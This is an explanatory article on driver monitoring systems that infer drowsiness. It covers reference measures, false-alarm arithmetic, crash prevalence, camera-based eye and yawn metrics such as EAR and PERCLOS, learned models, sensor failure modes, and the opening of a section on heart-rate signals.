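# Driver monitoring systems that infer drowsiness and emotion: accuracy, false alarms and privacy

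## What these systems try to detect, and how errors are counted

A driver monitoring system is equipment in a car, truck or bus that estimates the driver's state and responds with a warning or an intervention. It usually looks for drowsiness or distraction, and some developers also try to infer emotion. Because no sensor measures drowsiness directly, the system infers it from signs that tend to accompany it, such as drooping eyelids or unsteady steering.

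A car that displays a coffee cup and suggests a break may have based this on the driver's steering or face. Arakawa (2021), in *Trends and Future Prospects of the Drowsiness Detection and Estimation Technology*, describes a Honda system that uses the electric power steering to measure how often and how strongly the driver turns the wheel. In a Subaru Forester, a camera films the driver's face, and the car gives a warning if the eyes close.

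Honda uses indirect monitoring, which infers the driver's state from steering and lane position. Subaru uses direct monitoring, which measures the driver's face or body. Direct monitoring can also use sensors for heartbeat, breathing or skin conductance. Indirect monitoring needs little extra hardware, but it works only in some conditions. Mazda's version starts only above 65 km/h because it first has to learn how the driver normally handles the car. Bad weather and worn lane markings disrupt the measurements, and Arakawa points out that the method is useful only while the driver is holding the wheel.

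### The states themselves

*Detecting Driver Drowsiness Based on Sensors* (Sahayadhas, Sundaraj and Murugappan, 2012) defines drowsiness as an inclination to fall asleep. It depends on how well the driver last slept, the time of day and how long the drive has lasted. Fatigue is the broader loss of capacity that follows prolonged effort, and a well-rested person can have it at the end of a hard day without being able to nap. Long, monotonous driving produces both, and many authors use the two words interchangeably.

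A microsleep is an involuntary episode of sleep lasting up to several seconds. At 110 km/h a car covers about 90 metres in three seconds, so a microsleep can last long enough for the car to leave the road. Full sleep is easy to recognise, but a warning at that point comes late. A distracted driver, by contrast, may be wide awake and looking at a phone. Emotions such as anger or fear also have bodily signs, which overlap with those of drowsiness. Arakawa notes that stress and emotion both affect electrodermal activity (changes in skin conductance caused by sweat glands), so a change in that signal alone is not enough to identify which state produced it.

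### What counts as the truth

Researchers score a drowsiness detector by comparing its output with a reference measure, a second measurement that they treat as correct. Sleepiness has no equivalent of the breathalyser test for alcohol, so researchers choose among several imperfect reference measures, and their choice affects the detector's score.

The simplest way to measure drowsiness is to ask the driver. On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), drivers rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) through 5 (neither alert nor sleepy) to 9 (fighting sleep). Åkerstedt (2024), in *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, writes that he and his colleagues wanted a top step that anyone would recognise from experience. The ratings are related to danger. On a rural road, drivers at KSS 9 had a 25% risk of crossing a lane marking within the next five minutes. Åkerstedt considers self-rating by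 far the most sensitive indicator of worsening driving, better than any objective measure he has tried, though he helped to build the scale.

Self-rating misses sudden changes in drowsiness because researchers typically ask only every five minutes, and Sahayadhas and colleagues add that introspection wakes the driver up a little. Professional drivers may also play down their sleepiness for fear of losing a licence. *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents* (Aksoy, Arbatli and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study of 51 professional drivers. Time spent drowsy, judged by eye closure, correlated with the number of crashes (0.46), while scores on a sleepiness questionnaire did not (−0.02). This is limited evidence against self-rating because the questionnaire, the Epworth scale, covers habitual sleepiness over recent weeks and not the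 present moment. The study also counted a crash only if it fell during an eye-closure episode or within 30 seconds after one, so part of the correlation comes from how crashes were counted.

A second approach is to have trained people watch the driver. *Convergent validity of video-based observer rating of drowsiness* (Uchiyama, Sawai and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulator study from Toyota's research laboratories in which three raters scored five-second clips of drivers' faces from D1 (not drowsy, with quick eye movements and brisk blinks) to D5 (extremely drowsy, with closed eyes and a tilted head). Averaged over five minutes, the ratings agreed well with the other measures. The correlations, converted from the transformed values in the paper, were about 0.76 with the KSS and 0.86 with weaving in the lane. But the researchers analysed only 17 of their 24 recruits, those whose self-ratings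 ranged widely enough, and a group selected for large swings in sleepiness tends to show stronger correlations than an ordinary one.

Agreement was weaker on a real road. In *Observer Rated Sleepiness and Real Road Driving*, Anund, Fors and colleagues (2013) had 24 people drive on a Swedish motorway by day and by night, with an observer in the back seat who could see the driver's face on a screen. The observers captured the broad pattern, rating drivers sleepier at night and later in the drive, but they often missed changes as they happened. Drivers moved up a category of sleepiness 89 times, and the observer recorded a rise in only 15 of those cases.

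Brain waves, recorded through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), seem to be a more direct measure of drowsiness. As people become drowsy, activity grows in the alpha band, around 8 to 12 cycles a second, and in the slower theta band. Åkerstedt's group recorded train drivers at night and found surges of alpha activity when a driver nodded off and, for example, passed a red signal. But alpha and theta activity vary so much between people that a level typical of drowsiness in one person may be normal for another. In Uchiyama's simulator study, theta activity correlated only weakly with self-rated sleepiness (about 0.24). Interpreting EEG recordings also takes judgement. Arakawa cites a study in which two EEG professionals sometimes disagreed about the same participant.

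Reaction tests measure how sleepiness affects performance. In the psychomotor vigilance task, a person presses a button each time a signal appears, and a lapse is a missed or very slow response, usually one that takes more than half a second. When Åkerstedt tested people at four in the morning after a night without sleep, their misses on a similar task coincided with slow rolling eye movements and strong alpha activity. Nobody can safely do the task while driving. Uchiyama and colleagues ran it for ten minutes before each drive, which measured the driver's condition at the start but not during the drive.

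Lane position is always available and bears directly on safety. Researchers either count lane departures or compute the standard deviation of lateral position, which measures how much the car weaves. But alcohol, other drugs and curves also increase weaving. In the simulator, where the road was uniform, weaving rose with self-rated sleepiness. On the Swedish motorway, Anund and colleagues found almost no relation between the two, and the slight correlation (−0.08) was in the opposite direction.

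These measures can contradict each other within the same minute. Sahayadhas and colleagues describe an experiment with 20 drivers whose weaving averaged 0.26 metres at KSS 5 (neither alert nor sleepy) and 0.47 metres at KSS 9 (fighting sleep). Some drivers who rated themselves at KSS 9 still weaved less than 0.25 metres, which is steadier than the average at KSS 5. A warning at that moment counts as a hit if the reference is the KSS, but as a false alarm if the reference is lane position. A published accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which reference was used.

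### Counting hits and false alarms

Once researchers have chosen a reference, they sort each stretch of driving into one of four categories. The numbers below are invented and describe 100 hours of driving divided into 6,000 one-minute segments. The driver is drowsy in 120 of them, or 2%.

| | System warns | System stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver drowsy | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Driver alert | 294 | 5,586 | 5,880 |
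| Total | 402 | 5,598 | 6,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of drowsy cases that the system detects, here 108 of 120, or 90%. Specificity is the share of alert cases in which it gives no warning, here 5,586 of 5,880, or 95%. The positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, is much lower, at 108 of 402, or 27%. The other 294 warnings go to an alert driver. Dividing these by the 100 hours driven gives about 2.9 false alerts per hour, assuming that each wrongly flagged minute triggers a separate alert.

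The imbalance arises because drowsiness is rare. There are 49 alert minutes for each drowsy one, so a small error rate in the alert minutes produces more false warnings than a high success rate in the drowsy minutes produces correct ones. Accuracy, the share of all minutes that the system classifies correctly, does not show this imbalance. The detector in the table is 94.9% accurate, which is lower than the 98% accuracy of a device that never warned anyone.

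Anund and colleagues report that observers and drivers agreed in 73% of 921 comparisons on whether the driver's sleepiness had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. The driver's category had not changed in 759 of those comparisons, so an observer who always recorded "no change" would have agreed with the driver 82% of the time.

Two studies can report very different sensitivities for equipment that behaves identically if they count detections over different lengths of time. For example, if a driver is drowsy for ten minutes and the system chimes once, a minute-by-minute count records one hit and nine misses, while a count by episode records one hit and no misses.

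### How common drowsy driving is

The positive predictive value depends on how often drivers are drowsy, and estimates of that vary widely. Most of the figures here are American.

Police reports give the lowest count of drowsy-driving crashes. *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (Macek, 2026), written for an association of state highway safety offices with support from General Motors, cites federal data in which 1.5% of fatal crashes in 2023 involved a drowsy driver, with 633 deaths. Few people in the field believe these figures, because officers arrive after the impact has woken a surviving driver, who may not have noticed being drowsy or may not want to admit it. Many state report forms also don't let officers distinguish "not drowsy" from "could not tell".

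Cameras avoid the problem of hindsight. *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2018) used recordings of more than 3,500 volunteers who drove their own cars for months between 2010 and 2013. Trained coders went frame by frame through the last one to three minutes before each of 701 crashes. They classed a driver as drowsy if the eyes were closed in at least 12% of the frames. This is a threshold on PERCLOS, the percentage of time in a set window during which the eyes are at least 80% closed. By that test, drowsiness preceded 8.8% to 9.5% of all the crashes and 10.6% to 10.8% of those serious enough to report to the police. In the three-minute analysis, the share was 19% after dark and 6% in daylight.

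The method also has gaps. The researchers excluded another 204 crashes, mostly because glare, sunglasses or poor video hid the drivers' eyes. In a separate check of the final six seconds, coders judged a few more drivers drowsy because of yawning or slack muscles, although their eyes had not met the threshold. None of the crashes was fatal.

The best available estimate of how many fatal crashes involve drowsiness comes from a statistical model. Federal investigators examine a sample of tow-away crashes in depth, but they could not determine whether 82.9% of the drivers who died had been attentive. *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2024) uses the cases where investigators could determine this to model how drowsiness varies with the hour, the road, the type of crash and the driver's age, then fills in likely values for every car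 driver in a fatal crash. It estimates that 17.6% of fatal crashes involved a drowsy driver (95% confidence interval 11.9% to 23.4%), and that these crashes killed 29,834 people over five years. When the Foundation tested the model on cases with known answers, the estimated share was off by 0.7 percentage points on average. Few of those cases were fatal crashes, though, so the estimate assumes that drowsiness is related to these factors in the same way in fatal crashes as in other serious ones. It may still be too low, because investigators recorded drowsiness only when a driver had been sleeping or dozing. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, also cites the Foundation's older estimate of 21%, which would mean more than 8,300 deaths in 2021, compared with 6,726 under the newer model.

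Crashes are a small and unusual part of driving. In ordinary driving, drivers meet the PERCLOS eye-closure threshold about 6% of the time, according to *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results* by Dingus, who led the analysis Macek cites. Macek gives 1.57% and attributes it to the same eye-closure method, but this seems to be a mix-up. Dingus lists that figure separately from the eye-closure coding, and it appears to reflect only drowsiness that was obvious on the video.

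Surveys produce much larger percentages because they count people instead of minutes. Someone who struggles to stay awake for ten minutes in a month of commuting counts as one drowsy driver in a survey but adds almost nothing to the share of driving time spent drowsy. According to Macek, 19.5% of US adults in 2023 said that in the past 30 days they had driven when so tired that they had a hard time keeping their eyes open. In another poll, 60% said they had driven drowsy at some point in their lives. Fewer people report actually falling asleep at the wheel: 4.0% of the 92,102 adults in the survey behind *Drowsy Driving and Risk Behaviors* said they had done so in the previous 30 days. The surveys, videos and police files largely measure different things, and only the police figure looks plainly wrong.

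For a warning system, the relevant rate is the share of driving time in which the driver is drowsy. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the detector in the table is right in 27% of its warnings if drivers are drowsy in 2% of minutes, and in 53% if they are drowsy in 6%. Research datasets often contain a much higher share of drowsy driving than real roads do. About 30% of the simulator data that Jeon and colleagues collected for *Ensemble CNN to Detect Drowsy Driving with In-Vehicle Sensor Data* was drowsy driving, and at that rate the same detector would be right in 89% of its warnings. The rate also varies with the job and the time of day. In *Sleepiness while driving and shiftwork patterns among Korean bus drivers*, 10.2% of drivers on one shift system rated themselves at KSS 7 or above after lunch, compared with 39.7% on another. A system that gives too many false alarms for a commuter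 might work well for the second group of bus drivers.

### Where the systems are fitted

Drowsiness warnings are now common, and EU law requires them in new vehicles. Arakawa lists steering-based or lane-based systems from Honda, Mazda, Volvo and Jaguar, and camera-based systems from Toyota, Subaru and Nissan. Hino fits both kinds to its Selega coach, and other firms sell camera units that owners can add to older cars. General Motors introduced its driver camera in 2017 on the Cadillac CT6, as part of the Super Cruise hands-free driving system. It has since made the camera a separate feature that sounds a chime or vibrates the seat even when the driver is steering.

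## How a camera system turns a face into a drowsiness warning

A driver-facing camera typically takes 30 or more pictures a second, which software uses to decide whether to warn the driver. Most systems go through the same steps in order, and a mistake at an early step affects every later one. The system lights and films the face, locates it in the picture, marks points around the eyes and mouth, measures how far the eyes are open, tracks that measurement over time and warns the driver when it crosses a threshold.

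### Light, camera and face

The light in a car varies widely. The patent *System for monitoring eyes for detecting sleep behavior* requires a camera to work in anything from 5 lux, roughly a dimly lit street, to 5,000 lux, roughly an overcast day, and direct sun is many times brighter. A visible lamp pointed at the face would dazzle the driver at night, so manufacturers use near-infrared light, which lies just beyond red. Camera sensors detect it, but the human eye barely registers it.

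According to *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026), near-infrared cameras are now the usual choice inside the cabin. LEDs or small lasers light the face at 850 to 940 nanometres, in short, intense flashes synchronised with the camera's shutter. This reduces interference from sunlight, which also contains near-infrared. If a flash lasts one millisecond and the shutter opens only for that millisecond, instead of for the full 33 milliseconds between frames, the sensor collects all the light from the flash but only one thirty-third of the sunlight. Ordinary glasses let near-infrared through, but according to the same paper, some lens coatings block it, and the software can then fail without any sign of a fault.

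Next, the system locates the face. Older programs search for typical patterns of light and dark, such as a dark band of eyes above brighter cheeks, while newer ones use a neural network trained on labelled pictures. *Embodied Visual Perception for Driver Fatigue Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a system that draws a frame around each face and checks that it is the driver's and not a passenger's. If the system finds no face, it moves on to the next picture, so it measures nothing while the face is out of view.

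Another program then places landmarks, which are numbered points at fixed features such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lids. It learned where to put them from pictures that people had marked by hand. Sawant, Kamble and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio*, used a laptop webcam and MediaPipe Face Mesh, a free program from Google that marks 468 points. Landmarks are never exact, and Soukupová (2016), in *Eye Blink Detection Using Facial Landmarks*, puts the average error of a good program at under 5% of the distance between the eyes. If the centres of the eyes are 60 pixels apart, the average error could be just under 3 pixels, in a picture where an open eye may be only 9 pixels high.

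### Measuring the eye opening

Soukupová's thesis also sets out the eye aspect ratio (EAR), now the standard measure of eye opening. It uses six landmarks for each eye. Points p1 and p4 mark the corners, p2 and p3 lie on the upper lid, and p6 and p5 lie below them on the lower lid.

EAR = (|p2 − p6| + |p3 − p5|) / (2|p1 − p4|)

The vertical bars stand for the distance between two points, so the formula divides the average height of the opening by its width. An eye 30 pixels wide with both heights at 9 pixels has an EAR of (9 + 9) / (2 × 30) = 0.30. When the lids close until both heights are 3 pixels, the EAR falls to 0.10. Programs usually average the EARs of the two eyes, since both blink together.

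Because the EAR is a ratio, it stays the same when the driver leans towards the camera or tilts the head sideways, but it changes when the driver turns the head. At 45 degrees, the eye looks about 30% narrower, so an eye that is 30 pixels wide from the front appears about 21 pixels wide. If that eye is half closed, with heights of 6 pixels, its EAR is 0.28, almost the same as for a fully open eye seen from the front.

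The simplest detector compares the EAR with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.21, the eye in the example counts as open at 0.30 and closed at 0.10. But a driver with naturally narrow eyes may have heights of only 6 pixels when wide awake, which gives an EAR of 0.20, so the detector classifies the eyes as closed for the whole journey. Sawant and colleagues set a higher threshold, at around 0.25. Soukupová writes that the EAR of an open eye varies little between people, but the open eyes in her own test pictures averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, partly because she deliberately chose pictures with the eyes unusually wide open.

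Some systems do not use eyelid landmarks. *Development of Low-Cost Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System using Eye Centre Tracking* (Khan, Sharma and Arulalan, 2026) describes one that converts a small window around each eye to pure black and white and counts the white pixels. An open eye shows the dark iris, while a closed lid reflects the infrared light and appears white. In the paper's trials, the share of white pixels was about 15 percentage points higher when the eye was closed.

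### Calibrating to each driver

Systems usually account for differences between faces by measuring each driver first. In *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification*, Ersoy, Tatar and colleagues (2026) had people sit for five seconds with their eyes open and mouth closed, then set the eye threshold at 75% of each person's EAR. The table applies this rule to the worked example.

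| Eye | Heights (pixels) | EAR | Fixed threshold of 0.21 | Personal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average eye, open | 9 and 9 | 0.30 | Open | Open (threshold 0.225) |
| Average eye, closed | 3 and 3 | 0.10 | Closed | Closed (threshold 0.225) |
| Narrow eye, open | 6 and 6 | 0.20 | Closed (wrong) | Open (threshold 0.15) |
| Narrow eye, closed | 2 and 2 | 0.07 | Closed | Closed (threshold 0.15) |

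In the test, calibration cut the share of open eyes that the method wrongly classified as closed from 11% to 1.1%. Overall accuracy rose only from 91.7% to 93.2%, which implies that the share of closed eyes it recognised fell from 95% to about 86%.

Drowsiness is harder to detect in a driver who is already sleepy at the start. The patent *Impaired operator detection and warning system employing eyeblink analysis* describes an alarm that compares later blinks with a recording of the driver's "awake-state" blinks. This method relies on the driver having been alert during the recording. A driver whose EAR is 0.30 when alert might get into the car after a night shift with drooping lids and an EAR of 0.22. The program then treats 0.22 as normal and sets the threshold at 0.165 instead of 0.225. If the EAR later falls to 0.18, the program still counts the eyes as open, although the lids have covered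 60% of the distance from fully open to closed.

Other systems keep adjusting during the drive. *Comprehnsive Measurement and Evidential Evaluation of Driver Drowsiness and Alertness Warning System* (Balasubrahmanyan and Badusha, 2026) describes one that learns the driver's EAR and adapts the threshold to it. This helps when the light changes or the driver shifts in the seat, but the program can also adapt to drowsiness. Khan and colleagues set their threshold 10.8 percentage points above the average white share of the last ten seconds. A closed eye is about 15 points whiter than an open one, so long closures raise the average. With a simple ten-second average, a closed eye stops counting as closed once the eyes have been shut for 2.8 of the last ten seconds. Khan and colleagues give recent seconds more weight, so their system reaches this point sooner, and if the alarm hasn't sounded by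 then, it may not sound at all.

A car could avoid taking its baseline from a driver who is already sleepy by storing one from earlier, well-rested drives. It would then have to recognise who is driving, which makes the stored data more sensitive.

### From closed frames to PERCLOS

Everybody blinks, so a single frame showing closed eyes is little evidence of drowsiness. Many systems therefore calculate PERCLOS, the percentage of time the eyes are closed over a given period. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 1,800 frames in one minute. If the eyes are closed in 216 of them, PERCLOS is 216 / 1,800, or 12%, which is the AAA Foundation's threshold for drowsiness.

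PERCLOS comes from research for NHTSA at Virginia Polytechnic Institute in the early 1990s, where it was defined as the share of each minute in which a driver's eyes were 80% to 100% closed. *Research on Vehicle-Based Driver Status/Performance Monitoring* (Wierwille and Ellsworth, 1994) describes a three-year project to detect drowsiness from steering and lane position, which required a definition of drowsiness. Volunteers who had been up since 7 a.m. drove a simulator from about 12:30 to 3 a.m. An experimenter watched their eyelids on a monitor and tracked the movement by hand with a sliding control, while a computer recorded the control's position.

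The team did not think a real car could measure eye closure, so they used PERCLOS only as the target to predict from steering and lane measurements. They took each driver's first ten minutes as the baseline for those measurements, when the drivers were already tired.

Four years later, the Federal Highway Administration's *PERCLOS* brief argued for building an automatic sensor, after PERCLOS outperformed several rival devices in a laboratory study. In that study, people still scored the videos by eye, and glare from other equipment spoiled the recordings of 4 of the 14 men. The brief explains that PERCLOS reflects slow droops of the eyelid rather than ordinary blinks, which add little to the total because the lids are more than 80% closed only for an instant.

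Many later systems still call their measure PERCLOS but count much shallower closures. Ersoy and colleagues define PERCLOS as the time the eyes are closed divided by the total time, and they count an eye as closed when its EAR falls below 75% of its open value. In the worked example, where EAR runs from 0.30 fully open to 0.10 fully closed, that threshold is 0.225, and an eye at 0.225 is only 37.5% closed. An eye that is 80% closed would have an EAR of 0.14. An alert driver squinting into the sun could therefore have a high PERCLOS under the looser rule and a low one under the original. Soukupová describes an earlier method that is closer to the original definition. It takes the median opening as fully open and the average of the deepest blinks as fully closed, then sets the threshold 80% of the way from open to closed. But it needs the complete recording, so it cannot run during a drive.

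The length of the window also affects PERCLOS. *Tests of a New Drowsiness Characterization and Monitoring System* calculates it over 20 seconds instead of a minute, so a single closure of 2.4 seconds gives 12% rather than 4%. Longer windows respond more slowly but give steadier readings. Wierwille and Ellsworth found that averages over six minutes tracked people's performance on mental tasks better than averages over one, two or four minutes.

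### Blinks and eyelid speed

PERCLOS does not show how the closed time is divided. The 216 closed frames in the example amount to 7.2 seconds, which could be 18 slow blinks of 0.4 seconds each or three far more dangerous closures of 2.4 seconds each. Many systems therefore also measure how long each closure lasts.

A blink usually lasts 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, according to Soukupová. *A Comprehensive Survey of Driving Monitoring and Assistance Systems* counts any eye closure over 0.5 seconds as a microsleep. Soukupová's detector accepts closures of up to 0.7 seconds as blinks because the recordings she used contained blinks that long, so it would treat a 0.6-second closure as a blink even though the survey counts it as a microsleep.

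Blink frequency is a poor guide to drowsiness. The survey lists more frequent blinking as a sign of drowsiness, while *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection* reports that drowsy people blink less often than the normal ten times a minute. Soukupová puts the normal rate at 15 to 20. Both changes may well occur, but other causes easily outweigh them. Dry air, wind and stress increase blinking, and close visual attention such as reading can cut it to three or four blinks a minute.

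Eyelid speed is more informative. The lid normally moves faster the farther it travels in a blink, but in a drowsy person it moves more slowly over the same distance. Murray Johns, the Australian sleep researcher who also devised the Epworth sleepiness scale, measured this with the amplitude-velocity ratio, which is the distance the lid moves divided by its highest speed. If a lid travels 10 millimetres and peaks at 250 millimetres a second, the ratio is 0.04 seconds, or 4 centiseconds. If it peaks at only 143 millimetres a second, the ratio is 7 centiseconds. The units of distance cancel, so the ratio is the same whichever unit of distance the sensor uses.

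*BLINKER*, a paper on software that extracts blinks from EEG recordings, reports that Johns found values close to those two. Alert people averaged about 4 centiseconds, with a normal range of 2.5 to 5.7, and sleep-deprived people averaged about 7. The sleep-deprived people had both normal spells and spells of very long, slow blinks, which raised their average, so a system that samples only a few blinks can easily miss the slow ones.

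The Johns Drowsiness Scale combines such measurements into a score for each minute, from 0 (very alert) to 10 (very drowsy). Johns's patent application *Measuring Alertness* describes weighting and adding the ratios for closing and opening the eye and, optionally, the average length of blinks and other closures. *Caffeine may disrupt the impact of real-time drowsiness on cognitive performance* treats scores from 4.5 to 4.9 as a moderate risk and scores above 5 as critical.

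The equipment is a pair of glasses sold as Optalert, not a dashboard camera. *Objective assessment of drowsiness and reaction time during intermittent Ramadan fasting* describes a transmitter on the frame that sends 500 infrared pulses a second towards the edge of the upper lid, and a receiver that measures the reflection. Another of Johns's patents, *Alertness monitor*, covers measuring the light just before each pulse and subtracting it, which removes the effect of daylight. The high sampling rate is essential because the difference between 4 and 7 centiseconds is 30 milliseconds, less than the interval between two frames of a camera that takes 30 a second. Such a camera can measure long closures well, but it captures the downward movement of a normal blink in only a few frames and cannot reliably find its highest speed.

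### Yawns and head position

Yawning software uses the same kind of ratio for the mouth. The mouth aspect ratio in Ersoy and colleagues' system adds two distances between the upper and lower lip and divides the sum by twice the width of the mouth:

MAR = (|p63 − p67| + |p64 − p66|) / (2|p61 − p65|)

One system sets its yawn threshold at 140% of the driver's closed-mouth ratio. If that ratio is 0.30, the threshold is 0.42. A wide yawn might reach 0.80, but an open vowel in ordinary speech might reach 0.45 and also cross the threshold, because the ratio measures only how open the mouth is, not why it is open.

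A system can tell most speech from yawns by how long the mouth stays open. A yawn keeps it open for several seconds, while speech opens and closes it several times a second. Ersoy and colleagues average the last 15 frames, or half a second at 30 frames a second, which keeps most speech below the threshold. Singing is harder to filter out because a singer may hold a vowel for as long as a yawn. Many people also cover their mouth when they yawn, which hides it from the camera.

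The system averages the eye measurements in the same way, but averaging over half a second does not remove every blink. In the worked example, six fully closed frames (0.2 seconds) among nine open ones lower the average EAR to 0.22, just under the personal threshold of 0.225. The system must therefore also require the average to stay low for some time. Yawning, smiling and squinting also narrow the eyes, so a single yawn can register as two signs of drowsiness.

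Head position is another sign of drowsiness, since the head sinks forward as the neck muscles relax. A program can estimate the angle of the head by fitting a three-dimensional model of a face to the landmarks. Ersoy and colleagues use a simpler method and give a head-down warning when the vertical distance between the tip of the nose and eye level exceeds a limit. A driver looking down at the instruments or a phone produces much the same change. Looking down also lowers the upper eyelid, which reduces the EAR even though the driver is awake.

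### What learned models add

The EAR reduces each eye to six points and discards the rest of the picture, whereas a convolutional neural network uses the picture itself. The network slides small filters across the image, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these responses into larger shapes. *Real-Time Drivers' Drowsiness Detection and Analysis through Deep Learning* (Zaman, Chatterjee and Sharma, 2025) describes one such network. It takes a face picture of 96 × 96 pixels, applies 32 filters and then 64 more, and shrinks the result after each stage by keeping only the largest value in every block of four. The remaining 30,976 numbers feed a layer of 128 units, and a final layer gives the probability of each class, such as "drowsy" and "not drowsy".

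A neural network trained on cropped images of the eyes can use lashes, skin folds and shading, and it depends less on the exact position of each landmark. On still pictures, the networks that Ersoy and colleagues trained this way were 99.1% accurate, compared with 93.2% for thresholds set for each person. But a single frame from the middle of a blink can look exactly like one from a microsleep, so a network that processes each frame separately cannot tell them apart.

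Some systems use simple counting rules to track changes over time, and others use a model that takes in a sequence. One of Soukupová's detectors examines 13 successive eye aspect ratio (EAR) values, covering a little over 0.4 seconds, and is trained to recognise the dip and recovery that mark a blink. Recurrent networks carry a running summary from each frame to the next, so the length of an eye closure can affect the result. Transformers compare all the frames in a window with one another, so they can link a yawn to a slow blink half a minute later, but the computation grows quickly as the window lengthens. One minute of video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames and more than three million pairings, so designers have to shorten the window or summarise the frames first.

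In 2025 and 2026, researchers also tried vision-language models, which take images and a written question and reply in text. In principle, these models could tell singing from yawning by using the whole scene. *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems* (2026) presents a dataset of written descriptions of what drivers are doing. In *InCarEmo* (2026), a small model trained for the task recognised fatigue with 85% accuracy, compared with 66% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 38% for GPT-4o, which are general models. The small model had a large advantage because it had trained on the same dataset. The general models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do.

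A car's onboard computer limits how large such a model can be. At 30 frames a second, a program has 33 milliseconds to analyse each frame. The network that Zaman and colleagues describe has about four million weights, or adjustable numbers, which take up about 16 megabytes. A model with seven billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes at the usual precision, or 3.5 after heavy compression. The system in *Embodied Visual Perception for Driver Fatigue Monitoring Systems* runs entirely on one embedded chip, without a separate graphics processor. Khan and colleagues, who use no learned model for the eyes, run theirs on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, with parts that cost just under 50 dollars. Running a large model in the cloud would avoid the limit, but the car would have to transmit pictures of the driver and would lose the service wherever the connection failed.

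### From a score to a warning

Finally, the software combines the separate results. The embedded system does this with fixed rules based on eye closure, yawning and vehicle signals such as speed and steering angle. It has four alarm levels (none, low, medium and high) and responds to signs of fatigue by showing a picture on the display and playing a sound. The driver can switch the function off.

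On four test routes, the average delay between the start of the behaviour and the warning ranged from 1.09 to 1.34 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car covers 33 to 41 metres in that time. A warning based on PERCLOS takes longer because the closed time has to build up. PERCLOS reaches 12% over one minute only after the eyes have been closed for a total of 7.2 seconds, so a first microsleep of three seconds would not trigger a warning at that threshold. To catch both gradual drowsiness and sudden sleep, a system needs a slow rule for accumulated closure and a fast one for a single long closure.

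A system that escalates its warnings starts with mild advice and saves the loud alarm for stronger evidence, so an early false alarm is less annoying. But the warnings cannot restore alertness for long. In a second experiment, Federal Highway Administration researchers gave four sleep-deprived men recorded messages and vibrations during a reaction test. The warnings did not markedly reduce the men's lapses beyond the minute in which they were given, which leaves a drowsy driver little time to find somewhere to stop.

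### Sunglasses, sun, masks and hands

The camera can record a driver's eyes through many dark sunglasses, because their lenses absorb visible light but let near-infrared through. A lens that blocks near-infrared looks like a dark patch or a mirror in the image. Even a clear lens can reflect the system's own LEDs as bright spots that cover the pupil or the edge of the eyelid.

Landmark programs usually return a full set of points even if they cannot find the eye. Soukupová measured larger errors on closed eyes than on open ones and suggests that when these programs fail, they tend to place the points as if the eye were open. The system may therefore classify a sleeping driver as awake if the driver's glasses block infrared light.

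Where low sun falls directly on the face, the sensor's pixels reach their maximum value and the boundary between lid and eye disappears, while the other half of the face may lie in deep shadow. Short LED flashes and filters that admit only the LED's wavelength reduce the problem but do not remove it. The sun also makes alert drivers squint. At a tunnel entrance, the light drops within a fraction of a second, and the camera needs several frames to adjust its exposure. In its road tests, the embedded system produced occasional false alarms and misses at tunnel entrances and exits and in strong direct sun.

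A face mask hides the mouth, so the system can't detect yawns. It also covers the tip of the nose and the chin, which the software needs to estimate head angle, and makes the positions of the remaining facial landmarks less certain. A system that relies mainly on the eyes can still work because they stay visible.

Many cameras sit on the steering column or behind the wheel, where a hand, a spoke or the rim can block the camera's view of the face during a turn. A hand on the cheek or forehead also covers facial landmarks. In webcam tests by Sawant and colleagues, false alarms occurred mostly when people put a hand over part of the face or looked down, while extreme head positions and changing light more often caused missed detections.

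A separate check on picture quality can catch some of these failures. The embedded system has one module that measures blur and another that detects whether something covers the eyes. The software can then discard the frame and show the driver that monitoring has stopped, instead of treating a hidden eye as open or closed.

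## How heart, skin and breathing signals are read for drowsiness

Sleepiness also changes a driver's heartbeat, sweating and breathing, which sensors can measure when sunglasses or glare hide the eyes. These changes come from the autonomic nervous system, which controls the body's involuntary functions. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action by speeding up the heart and making the palms sweat, while its parasympathetic branch slows the heart, mainly through the vagus nerve. As a person gets sleepier, the balance usually shifts towards the parasympathetic branch, so the heart slows, the palms dry and breathing becomes slower and more regular.

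A slower heart rate is the best-documented of these changes. In *Exploring Neuro-Physiological Correlates of Drivers' Mental Fatigue Caused by Sleep Deprivation*, 11 people each drove for 30 minutes, once well rested and once short of sleep. Their heart rates averaged 69.9 beats a minute when rested and 61.8 when sleep-deprived, and the rate fell in all 11. *Detecting driver fatigue using heart rate variability* (Lu, Sjörs Dahlman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 studies. Average heart rate fell with fatigue in every study that measured it except one, which found no significant change. *Cardiac indices of driver fatigue across in-lab and on-road studies* (Musicant, Richmond-Hacham and Botzer, 2024) pooled 39 studies and found that many heart measures respond to fatigue, but by amounts that vary greatly between studies.

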